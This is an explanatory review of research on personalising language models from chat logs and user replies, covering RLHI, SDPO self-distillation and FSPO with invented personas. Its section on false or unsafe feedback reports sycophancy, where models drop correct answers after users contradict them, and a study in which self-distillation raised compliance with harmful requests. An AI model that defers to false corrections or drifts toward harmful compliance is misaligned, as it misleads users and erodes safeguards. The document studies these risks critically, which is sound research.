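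The category is broad. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a particular world, and then how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it reveals which perspective the user values, but it could equally be an ordinary follow-up question. GPT-4o also received only the user's two messages, without the answer between them, so it could not check whether the answer had failed. The 26.51% is therefore the share of messages that continue a task and add something to it, only some of which are complaints.

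### From messages to personas

For training, Jin and colleagues kept English-speaking users with between 3 and 100 conversations, because they found that heavier use often came from automated programs. A language model then selected the users who had given meaningful feedback. To create each persona, the researchers gave a language model only the user's own messages and asked it for up to five points on how the user prefers the assistant to respond.

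Among 5,000 users, 84.5% appeared to prefer a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. Users were more divided on length, with 49.9% preferring expansive answers and 36.0% concise ones. They were also more divided on difficulty, with 59.8% wanting expert-level answers and 24.1% wanting answers a beginner could follow. A persona can add little on tone, because training on all users' data together would teach the model the majority's preference anyway. It can add more on length and difficulty, where preferences vary more.

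A model infers these preferences from people's messages, so someone who asks only about work may seem to have more serious tastes than they do. Still, there is some reason to expect an old persona to stay useful. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that their habits changed very little over six months, although it measured how they used the assistant, not what kind of answers they liked.

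Jin and colleagues also replaced every ChatGPT reply in the data with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were going to train. In RLHI, Llama writes both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the gains can't have come from moving away from outdated ChatGPT answers, as DRIFT's might have. However, the users were reacting to the deleted replies. One user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay complained, "i said 2000 + word", but Llama's replacement essay might already have been long enough.

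### One user, two methods

Suppose a user called Ines runs a small bakery. In past conversations she has written "skip the intro" and "what's that for 40 loaves?", so her persona records that she prefers worked figures and no introductions. She now asks how to price a new rye loaf. The model answers with a general essay on costs and competitors, and she replies, "Can you do it with actual numbers?"

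The method that Jin and colleagues call User-Guided Rewrites turns her reply into a preference pair:

1. The classifier labels her message as a renewed attempt with feedback, which marks the essay as unsatisfactory.
2. Llama revises the essay in the light of her message. The new answer adds €1.10 for ingredients, €1.40 for labour and €0.50 for other costs, and works out that a 40% margin requires a price of €5.
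3. A reward model reads her persona and scores both answers. Jin and colleagues discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the essay or if the pair fails further quality checks.
4. If the pair survives, the rewrite becomes the preferred answer to her original question and the essay becomes the rejected one.

The rewrite instructions forbid a much longer answer unless the user asks for one. They also require a safe answer even if the user wants something else, which guards against the model learning from people who push it towards harmful content.

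Later, Ines asks how long a sourdough starter keeps in the fridge and leaves without reacting to the answer. The other method, User-Based Rewards, can still use this request. The model writes 64 answers with her persona in its prompt, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores each one given the request and the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. The highest might be a feeding schedule with quantities, and the lowest a chatty history of sourdough.

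Ines has not confirmed that she would choose the schedule. She influences the pair only through her persona and the scores the reward model produces from it. Taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 answers gives a clear contrast, but it also tends to select the answers that the reward model most overrates or underrates.

### Adding the persona to DPO

Both methods train the model with a version of DPO in which the persona p accompanies the prompt x:

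```
loss = −log σ( β·log[ π(y_w|x,p) / π_ref(y_w|x,p) ] − β·log[ π(y_l|x,p) / π_ref(y_l|x,p) ] )
```

For the rye loaf, x is the original question, y_w the worked calculation and y_l the essay. Training makes the calculation more probable, and the essay less probable, when the prompt contains a persona like Ines's. (Jin and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, in which form training would have to maximise it.)

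Including a persona in each prompt keeps different users' preferences from cancelling out. The model can learn to write short answers for users who want them and long answers for the rest. It can also do this for new users, because it learns to respond to a description of the user rather than memorising each user's preferences.

A persona may also help when the original request gives no hint of the correction, as was often the case in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Ines's question does not mention numbers, but her persona does, which gives the model a basis for including them. The model still has to guess if a correction concerns something the persona leaves out.

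### Testing on later conversations

To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues built a benchmark called WildChat UserEval from 100 users with at least ten conversations each. They used each user's last five conversations for testing and the earlier ones as a record of the user's preferences. The model being tested answered each user message, and OpenAI's o3 compared its answer with ChatGPT's original reply.

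The judge gave three verdicts. For personalisation, it wrote a persona from the earlier conversations and chose the answer that better fitted that persona. For instruction-following, it chose the answer that followed the user's request more faithfully and was of higher quality. For the overall verdict, it weighed both and picked the answer it predicted the user would choose.

Each model took the test twice, once with only the current conversation and once with a persona that it had written from the user's earlier conversations. The table gives win rates against ChatGPT in per cent, with the result without a persona before the slash and the result with one after it:

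| Training | Personalisation | Instruction-following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 38.2 / 39.8 | 30.6 / 29.2 | 32.5 / 31.3 |
| Answers rewritten from scratch | 52.5 / 54.6 | 41.3 / 40.4 | 46.3 / 47.3 |
| User-Guided Rewrites | 54.6 / 62.5 | 45.5 / 44.5 | 52.0 / 54.9 |
| User-agnostic rewards | 52.7 / 54.2 | 43.3 / 42.8 | 47.9 / 48.4 |
| User-Based Rewards | 61.0 / 62.3 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 51.3 / 52.5 |

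Both RLHI methods beat their baselines on all three measures. The opponent was not strong by later standards, since Zhao and colleagues report that 76% of WildChat conversations used GPT-3.5-Turbo. Adding a persona to the prompt improved personalisation for every model but slightly reduced instruction-following, so describing the user's general tastes seems to draw some attention away from the request itself.

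### How much of the gain is personal

User-agnostic rewards are the best baseline for separating the effect of personas from that of general training. Jin and colleagues trained this model on the same prompts as User-Based Rewards, and with the same online form of DPO with 64-fold sampling, but the reward model did not see the personas. This general training raised the personalisation score by 14.5 points, from 38.2 to 52.7, and scoring with personas added another 8.3, to reach 61.0. On the overall verdict, general training raised the score by 15.4 points, from 32.5 to 47.9, and personas added 3.4, to reach 51.3.

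Nearly two-thirds of the improvement in personalisation, and over four-fifths of the overall improvement, therefore required no knowledge of the user. A judge deciding which answer suits Ines will often choose the one that is better for any user. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that, among real users, individual training did only slightly better than pooled training.

It is not obvious that the remaining points are personal either, because these scores come from the test without personas. The model could have learned habits that suit most users, such as a serious tone. Separate overall win rates for the first message of a conversation and for later messages help to decide this:

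| Training | First message, without / with persona | Later messages, without / with persona |
|---|---|---|
| User-agnostic rewards | 50.6 / 50.6 | 46.8 / 47.5 |
| User-Based Rewards | 50.3 / 54.7 | 51.7 / 51.6 |

Without a persona, the two models performed equally well at the first message, when they knew nothing about the user beyond the request. User-Based Rewards did better only when the model had a persona or an ongoing conversation to draw on. This is what one would expect if it had learned to adapt to the user, because habits that pleased everybody should have helped at the first message too.

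However, the numbers imply only about 1,700 comparisons for each model, including 500 first messages, so chance could move a first-message win rate by around four points in either direction. Jin and colleagues give no margins of error.

The 8.3-point gain in personalisation, for which there is no such breakdown, may partly reflect longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, which has no information about users, User-Based Rewards scored 83.4% and user-agnostic rewards scored 73.3%. After a correction for length, the scores were 77.9% and 77.0%, so the model trained with personas probably writes longer answers. UserEval has no correction for length.

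User-Guided Rewrites offer clearer evidence of personalisation. Adding a persona to the prompt raised the personalisation score of the model trained on these rewrites by 7.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the model trained on answers rewritten from scratch. Jin and colleagues do not report a test in which the models receive another user's persona. If that raised the score almost as much, the benefit would have little to do with the individual user.

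User-Guided Rewrites scored only 35.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after the length correction, far below User-Based Rewards, the other RLHI method. This gap should not count against learning from feedback, because the two methods also trained differently. User-Guided Rewrites used pairs prepared in advance, while User-Based Rewards used online DPO, which generates and ranks new answers as the model changes. *WildReward* (2026) compared these two forms of training with a different reward model and found significant gains from online DPO but almost none from prepared pairs.

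### Human and automatic judges

Jin and colleagues also recruited ten people, who each judged 50 randomly chosen turns without knowing which model had written which answer. This time the comparison was with the original Llama model. User-Guided Rewrites had a win rate of 72.6% and User-Based Rewards 74.0%, which supports the finding that RLHI improves the answers.

It does not show how much of the improvement comes from personalisation. WildChat's users are anonymous, so the participants were almost certainly judging on behalf of strangers. There was also no human comparison with the model trained on user-agnostic rewards, and those rewards had accounted for most of the gain in the automatic test.

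The evidence for personalisation depends on o3, which inferred each user's persona and then scored answers against it. Testing on later conversations is sensible, because a model can't succeed by repeating what the user said before. But if o3 wrongly infers from Ines's businesslike questions that she likes formal prose, it will score formal answers higher, and a model that has made the same mistake will do well. Such shared mistakes are more likely because the models under test wrote their personas with the same prompt as o3.

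*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared automatic judges with real users of a personalised research tool. Four LLM judges were given the same context as the users, plus six examples, and asked to predict whether a user would like an output. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer. Judging chat replies may be easier, but Jin and colleagues do not report how often o3 agreed with the actual users, who could not be asked.

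### The quality filter

Without quality filtering, training on raw feedback from the logs with User-Guided Rewrites improved the user-based score by only 2.5 points and the average on standard benchmarks by 3.3. When a reward model filtered the data, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points. These figures do not exactly match their main tables, but the discrepancy is far smaller than the difference made by filtering.

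The filter requires a rewrite to score at least as well as the original, and it also uses a method from *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Yu and colleagues reasoned that an unclear prompt makes a model guess, so its answers are poor and differ widely. They therefore remove prompts whose rejected answer is short, has a low score or scores far below the chosen one. When they trained the same Llama model on WildChat prompts without any user feedback, this filter raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.4 points, to 57.8%. Selecting good prompts therefore has a large benefit even without personalisation.

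Jin and colleagues allow a maximum score difference of 1. If Athene's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each remaining rewrite has a 50% to 73% chance of being preferred to the original. The filter removes rewrites that score lower than the original, but also those that score much higher.

It could also remove unusual preferences. If Ines asks for the price in a single line with no explanation, a reward model trained to favour thorough answers may score the short rewrite below the long original. The pair is then removed, even though the rewrite is what she wanted. Her persona should prevent this, but only if the reward model gives it enough weight.

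*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models pick, from two good answers, the one that meets a particular person's criteria. Without information about the user, the best model reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. Adding the user's past questions and explanations made ordinary reward models less accurate. Turning that history into a list of likely criteria restored their accuracy and often improved it. An RLHI persona resembles such a list, which counts in favour of the design, but Jin and colleagues do not report how accurately Athene applies a persona.

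A general reward model may miss many real preferences. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) found that one such model agreed with the choices of PRISM participants from seven countries only 58.55% of the time on average. Unlike Jin and colleagues, they kept the pairs on which the model and participants disagreed as training data, because those pairs might show what was distinctive about a country.

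Reward models trained on all of a country's pairs agreed with 62% of its participants' choices overall but only 27% of the distinctive ones. Training on the disagreements alone raised agreement on distinctive choices to 63% but lowered overall agreement to 47%. Because a large disagreement can also be an error, Oh and colleagues then gave the most extreme pairs less weight. This raised overall agreement to 63% but lowered agreement on distinctive choices to 41%. The results show that a filter can raise average quality while making results worse for people whose preferences differ from the average. They do not show how many individual preferences RLHI loses, because they concern countries and a reward model that was given no personas.

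### Many users or a few

The training data for User-Guided Rewrites came from 1,268 users, most of whom contributed only a few interactions. Jin and colleagues compared it with equally large datasets from ten users with many conversations each. The model trained on data from 1,268 users achieved higher win rates on UserEval and gained more from additional data. *WildReward* also found that reward models trained on WildChat feedback improved as the number of users increased.

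This fits the idea that the model learns a general skill of following personas, for which ten examples would be very few. But adding users also adds topics and kinds of request, which could improve a model without any personalisation. A comparison that kept the topics the same would separate the two effects. The result also doesn't show how much data a model needs about any one person.

The users in the data may not be typical either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that WildChat contains an unusually large share of highly proficient users, and Jin and colleagues narrowed the selection further to people who had given meaningful feedback. A persona for someone who asks two questions and never comments on the answers would be based on much less information.

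### Simulated mathematics students and fixed logs

Jin and colleagues also tried User-Guided Rewrites on reasoning. They had no public dataset of real users discussing difficult mathematics, so they took 10,000 incorrect solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed out the first mistake with a remark such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and Llama revised the solution. After Llama was trained on the resulting pairs, its average accuracy on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

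The simulated user never supplied the correct answer, but it could always point to the first mistake because a human annotator had already found it. A student who needs help with a problem often can't locate the mistake. This part of the study also had no baseline trained on solutions rewritten without feedback. It suggests that pointing out errors can help a model reason better, but it used no personas, so it provides no evidence about personalisation.

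The main experiments used past conversations with real users. These users never saw the trained model's answers, so they couldn't object to a wrong persona or to a preference applied in the wrong place. If the model gave Ines a cost calculation when she wanted advice on consoling an employee, the logs would contain no complaint. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from users' reactions to its own answers.

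## Learning from the user's next message by self-distillation

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to update a deployed model from each user reply to its answers. The method keeps the original answer and works out which of its words the model would have been less likely to write if it had known what the user would say next. This requires no reward model. It also requires no second answer, whereas RLHI builds explicit preference pairs.

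When a user complains that an answer is in the wrong format, a chat model can often correct it, but the improvement lasts only while the complaint is in the prompt. Self-distillation, which SLIFT also uses, trains the model to keep the improvement when the complaint is no longer in the prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) for programming and mathematics, and Kleine Buening and colleagues applied it to ordinary conversation.

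### Scoring the same answer twice

An interaction consists of the conversation up to and including the user's request (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). A conversation with four follow-up messages yields four overlapping interactions.

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model generates one at a time. After the user replies, the same model recalculates the probability of every token in its answer, this time with the reply in its prompt. A short note introduces the reply as a future message that should guide the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the model with this extra text the hindsight policy, "policy" being the usual term in reinforcement learning for a model that chooses what to do. The change in a token's log-probability is its advantage:

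```
A_i = log[ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]
```

Here y_i is the i-th token of the answer, and y_<i denotes the tokens before it. Training lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage, which are less likely in hindsight, and raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The table uses made-up probabilities to illustrate the calculation:

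| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability in hindsight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| the comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

The comma's advantage is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. It gets nearly all of the penalty because the answer should have stopped there instead of continuing. After "YES, water is", the word "wet" is the obvious next word with or without the complaint, so its probability barely changes. A preference pair would record only that the whole answer was worse than another one.

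### The loss and the algorithm

Training makes the model's ordinary behaviour more like its behaviour in hindsight by minimising this loss:

```
loss = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y_<i) )
```

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. The bar over the second π means that each update treats the hindsight policy as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the user's reply.

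At each position, the KL term equals the average advantage of all the tokens the model could have written there, with the sign reversed. Suppose that after "YES" the model can only write a comma or end the answer. The probability of the comma falls from 0.60 to 0.05, an advantage of −2.48, and the probability of ending the answer rises from 0.40 to 0.95, an advantage of +0.87. The average advantage is 0.60 × (−2.48) + 0.40 × 0.87, or about −1.1, so this position adds about 1.1 to the loss.

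Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that using only the tokens that the model actually wrote gives the same update on average. They use this simpler version in their experiments:

1. The model reads the conversation and writes an answer.
2. The user sends another message. If the user leaves instead, the model learns nothing from that answer.
3. The same model rescores its answer with the new message in the prompt.
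4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
5. The updated model answers the next request, and the cycle repeats.

A single token can have a very large effect. If its probability fell from 0.60 to 0.0001, its advantage would be −8.7. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a related system that trains personal agents on users' replies and corrections. The system limits the size of these advantages to keep training stable.

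SDPO doesn't need a separate step to find feedback, a step that was a major source of error in earlier work on chat logs. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the advantages for 24 example interactions. When the user's next message asked for a more formal version of an e-mail, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had large negative advantages. When it instead asked for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the e-mail. The signal can therefore separate relevant from irrelevant replies, but 24 chosen cases can't show how reliably it does so.

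In the e-mail example, Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the model to write more formally the next time the user needs help with a work e-mail, but the user may have wanted only the first one to be formal.

### The link to a hidden reward

Researchers often describe alignment as maximising a reward r(x, y) that represents how much the user values an answer. Nobody can observe this reward directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the advantage of a whole answer is related to it:

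```
average over o of log[ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)
```

The average covers the replies that the user might send, and Z is a normalising term. The result needs three assumptions:

- The user is more likely to send replies with a higher reward, according to p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)).
- The model treats the reply as evidence in the way that Bayes' rule requires, so that π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y).
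- The reward of an answer is the average reward of the replies that follow it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call this a highly stylised picture of users and models and note that a language model does not literally apply Bayes' rule to its prompt.

Even if the assumptions held, the result would be weaker than the corresponding one for DPO. DPO's extra term depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two answers, but in SDPO, Z also depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel. If every possible reply to an answer had a reward of 5, then r and log Z would both be 5 and the average advantage would be 0. The average advantage would also be 0 if every reply had a reward of 0. Raising the advantage therefore doesn't necessarily raise the reward, and the case for SDPO depends mainly on experiments.

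### Training on logged conversations

For general training, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for revision. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the remaining 14,000 yielded around 50,000 interactions.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so the models being trained rescored text they had not written. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a biased approximation of the original loss.

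They tested four models before and after training. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores include the correction for length. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. Arena-Hard-v2 has separate scores for mathematics and coding and for creative writing, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. All scores are percentages:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
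|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller or less well-trained models interpret users' replies less reliably. They chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may partly explain why its gain was the largest. Many of the other changes are small. On IFEval, for example, Olmo3-7B-DPO's improvement amounts to one prompt out of 541.

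They then trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. It reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.5% on IFEval. These gains were about half those from WildFeedback, so selecting conversations for feedback helped. The unselected data did little damage to the mathematics and coding score, which fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gains from self-distillation did not come from imitation. They do not report training with users' replies shuffled between conversations, which would show how much of the improvement depends on what each user wrote.

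This part of the work trains one model on everyone's replies without identifying who sent them, so it is not personalisation.

### A test with the opposite result

Li and colleagues used SDPO as a baseline for their own method, SLIFT. They trained Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model on 15,000 interactions from WildFB, another dataset derived from WildChat. With SDPO, both models got worse on all four measures: IFEval, AlpacaEval, MMLU-Pro and a win rate against the logged answers. The losses ranged from 1.7 to 3.1 points, well above the typical variation across five training runs. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5% to 41.8%, whereas in the original study the same model had improved by 2.6 points.

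Li and colleagues copied the original learning rate and number of passes through the data, but they used different conversations and trained a LoRA adapter. They were also promoting a rival method. It isn't clear which difference reversed the result, but SDPO's benefit on real conversations is evidently less dependable than the first study suggested.

One possible cause is the quality of the feedback. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first reply to each answer was about that answer, helped diagnose a problem, was specific and was actionable. Only 50.4% of the real replies in WildFB met all four conditions, compared with 97.0% of simulated users' replies in another dataset.

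SLIFT's first add-on uses a form of SDPO that learns only from necessary corrections. With this add-on, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 82.6% to 84.4% on IFEval, and it also improved on AlpacaEval, to 47.0%. This suggests that selecting feedback matters, but the add-on also used a higher learning rate and an extra term that kept the model close to its original behaviour.

The form of the feedback matters too. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on reasoning problems with comments from a second model. Comments that followed the solution step by step changed mainly the tokens where the reasoning failed. A reference solution instead put pressure on every token, even in correct steps, because it was worded differently. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the step-by-step comments. A user who pastes in a rewritten paragraph might similarly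 push the model to change words that were fine.

SDPO also needs a model that can already use feedback. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that when a base version of Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics with SDPO, its score dropped to zero within 20 steps. The paper also warns that SDPO can suppress words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark the points where a model reconsiders its reasoning.

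### Learning a simulated user's style

To personalise a model, Kleine Buening and colleagues updated it as it conversed with one simulated user at a time. Unlike the people in the WildChat logs, this user reacted to answers from the model being trained.

In the first test, Qwen3-4B summarised texts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, simulated the user and judged the results. The trained model's win rate against its original version was over 85% after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so the first 50 amounted to only about three updates.

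Kleine Buening and colleagues compared SDPO with the original model given a full description of the user's preferences in its prompt. SDPO matched this baseline and sometimes did better, although it had to learn the preferences from the user's replies. The comparison also shows that a short text in the prompt works well for preferences this simple, provided that someone knows what to write.

In another test, the user switched to the opposite preferences, for detailed and professional writing, after 250 interactions. The model soon reversed what it had learned. An assistant in long-term use needs to adapt like this because people's preferences change, but a few days of unusual requests could also undo an old preference that still applied.

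Kleine Buening and colleagues then taught Qwen3-8B three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The simulated user disliked emojis, filler such as "Good question", and long lists and heavy formatting. For each preference, they compared the current model with the version from just before they introduced that preference. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned new ones. But the three are compatible, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle preferences that conflict in some situations but not in others.

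All of these users were simulated, and their preferences were almost entirely about style. They were also unusually helpful, because their instructions told them to comment briefly on whether the answer suited their profile and on nothing else. A real user might change the subject, leave, or complain about something unrelated to a lasting preference.

The judge received the same profile as the simulated user, with instructions to consider only style and complexity, not factual correctness. An answer shortened by omitting an important fact could therefore win. In the summarisation tests, one model served as both user and judge, so the trained model may partly have learned what that particular model classes as casual writing. Kleine Buening and colleagues found Qwen3-8B too unreliable for the later test with three preferences and replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5.

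Another group, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, reproduced the fast adaptation in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), also with simulated users. They tested self-distillation on three newer models and measured average win rates of 84.5% to 89.0% over 250 interactions. The win rates were only 57% to 70% when the evidence came from facts that users had mentioned across several sessions.

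Hwang and colleagues also found that performance could decline as a user's history grew. Adding summaries and written guesses about the user's preferences, which the system revised over time, made results more stable and raised average win rates to between 88% and 92%.

### When users reward false or unsafe answers

Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." If the model defers to the user, the probability of "Canberra" might fall from 0.95 to 0.50 in hindsight, an advantage of −0.64. This kind of sycophancy normally ends with the conversation, but training with SDPO would change the model's weights and make the correct answer less likely in later conversations in which nobody had mentioned Sydney.

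The near-zero advantages for irrelevant replies do not protect against false corrections, which are highly relevant to the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that SDPO alone cannot distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and that a user could gradually steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets a reply, but did not test this.

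Training on WildFeedback did not make Qwen3-8B noticeably less truthful. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 36.6% before training and 36.5% afterwards. But the WildFeedback conversations came from many users, most of whom had no reason to insist on the same falsehood. One person who repeatedly corrected a personal model in the same wrong direction would affect it much more consistently.

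The harm depends on how readily a model changes its answers when challenged. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers when told they were wrong, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. A bare "that's wrong" could teach such a model to avoid many correct answers.

Choosing a less compliant model may not solve the problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how often models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions after someone suggested a different answer. Half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the source was described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted the suggestion only 27% of the time,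 compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

In open models, Shapira and colleagues also removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, which made the models respond less to reliable corrections. They did not study SDPO, but its hindsight policy depends on the same ability to revise an answer in response to new text, so a model that resists false corrections may also learn less from true ones.

Training of this kind can make a model less safe even when the user wants nothing harmful. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) used a setup similar to that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Qwen3-14B was trained on 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused, with simulated users who praised the refusals. Its compliance rate on a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The rate reached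 55% when the model learned from answers it had written without seeing the feedback, as in the online form of SDPO.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, where much of a model's safety training has its effect. Each updated model provides the target for the next update, so small changes can accumulate. The researchers reported results from the stage of training when the models complied most. An ordinary user would also rarely send only harmful requests. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem in early tests, but the researchers found some that did when the feedback was fixed.

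## Training on invented users and testing on real ones

Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO) can train a model without any data from real users. Singh and colleagues taught a small model to adapt to invented people, then tested it on real people after each had chosen between two answers nine times. Unlike the anonymous users in WildChat, these participants could judge the personalised answers themselves. The method depends on people invented by a language model being similar enough to real ones.

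### Each user as a separate task

Ordinary preference training teaches a model one task, predicting which answer people in general prefer. FSPO treats each user as a separate task, and the model must predict what that person prefers from a few of their earlier choices. Researchers call this approach meta-learning because it trains the model to learn new tasks quickly. The data must show which choices came from the same user but needs no other information about the user.

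A training step works like this:

1. The program picks a user and a random sample of that user's choices.
2. It puts these in the prompt as examples, each with a question, two answers and a label for the preferred one.
3. It adds a new question from the same user's data.
4. Training makes the answer this user preferred more probable and the rejected one less probable.

If one user prefers to learn cooking from a recipe book and another from a YouTube video, the same answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The model can get both right only by using the examples of each user's choices in the prompt. It can adapt to a new user with just a few such examples and no change to its weights.

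FSPO works with DPO, but Singh and colleagues mainly used a related loss called IPO. With D standing for the user's example choices, it is:

```
h = log[ π(y_w|x,D) / π_ref(y_w|x,D) ] − log[ π(y_l|x,D) / π_ref(y_l|x,D) ]

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²
```

The quantity h measures how far training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO sets a target for h and penalises the model when h is above or below it. The target limits how much a single pair of answers can change the model. Training minimises the average loss over users, samples of examples and new questions.

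### Describing the user before answering

In an optional step called user description rationalisation (RAT), the model writes a description of the user from the example choices before it answers. This description is added to the prompt with the examples and the question. To train this step, Singh and colleagues had the model write several descriptions and preferred those closer in meaning to the user's true persona. This is easy with invented users because each has a known description.

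In one example, the true persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America who likes dark humour and is interested in living in a van. The model describes the user as valuing nature, personal growth and human connection over technology and possessions. This captures some of her general outlook but not her age, job or sense of humour. When she asks about volunteering, the model suggests community gardens and conservation work, which fit the description but don't use her experience of travel or writing.

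A few choices can't reveal much more. Telling 1,500 personas apart would take at least eleven yes-or-no labels, and eight can separate only 256. Most labels also provide less than one bit of information. If 90% of users choose the same answer to a question, a label provides 0.47 bits on average. The questions may also provide some information about the user, since a person who asks about retirement is probably not 20.

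Singh and colleagues restricted the input to labels because they thought this could help the model transfer from synthetic users to real ones. This is probably because a list of choices has the same form whoever made it, while a synthetic user's messages might not resemble a real person's.

### Building 1,500 people

Roleplay has the most users of the three datasets that Singh and colleagues built for FSPO. It covers everyday questions such as what to cook or where to travel. The researchers generated 30 personas for each combination of age, place and gender, or 1,500 in total. GPT-4o wrote questions that anyone might ask and questions tied to a particular trait.

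The answers had to differ enough for users to disagree about them. Sampling from one model ten times produced answers with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same meaning. Singh and colleagues therefore asked a model to list different viewpoints on each question and then write an answer from each. This lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

A language model then chose between pairs of answers on behalf of each persona, and the researchers discarded any pair if swapping the order of the two answers changed the model's choice.

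The first personas were too vague for the labelling model to choose consistently. If a persona didn't specify a diet, for example, the model might choose a vegan cake on one occasion and a steakhouse on another. Singh and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4o each persona with a series of answer pairs. If the persona gave no basis for a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time. The researchers then used the completed persona to relabel all of that user's pairs.

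To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly and calculated the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. The maximum entropy for a two-way choice is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Refinement reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single pair, that would correspond to the labels going from a 66–34 split to 97–3.

The method needs users whose tastes differ but who each choose consistently. If all the users had similar tastes, the model could learn those tastes and ignore the examples. The model would also learn to ignore the examples if each user's choices were inconsistent, because they would not help to predict the next choice. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because some overlap lets the model apply what it learns from one user to the next.

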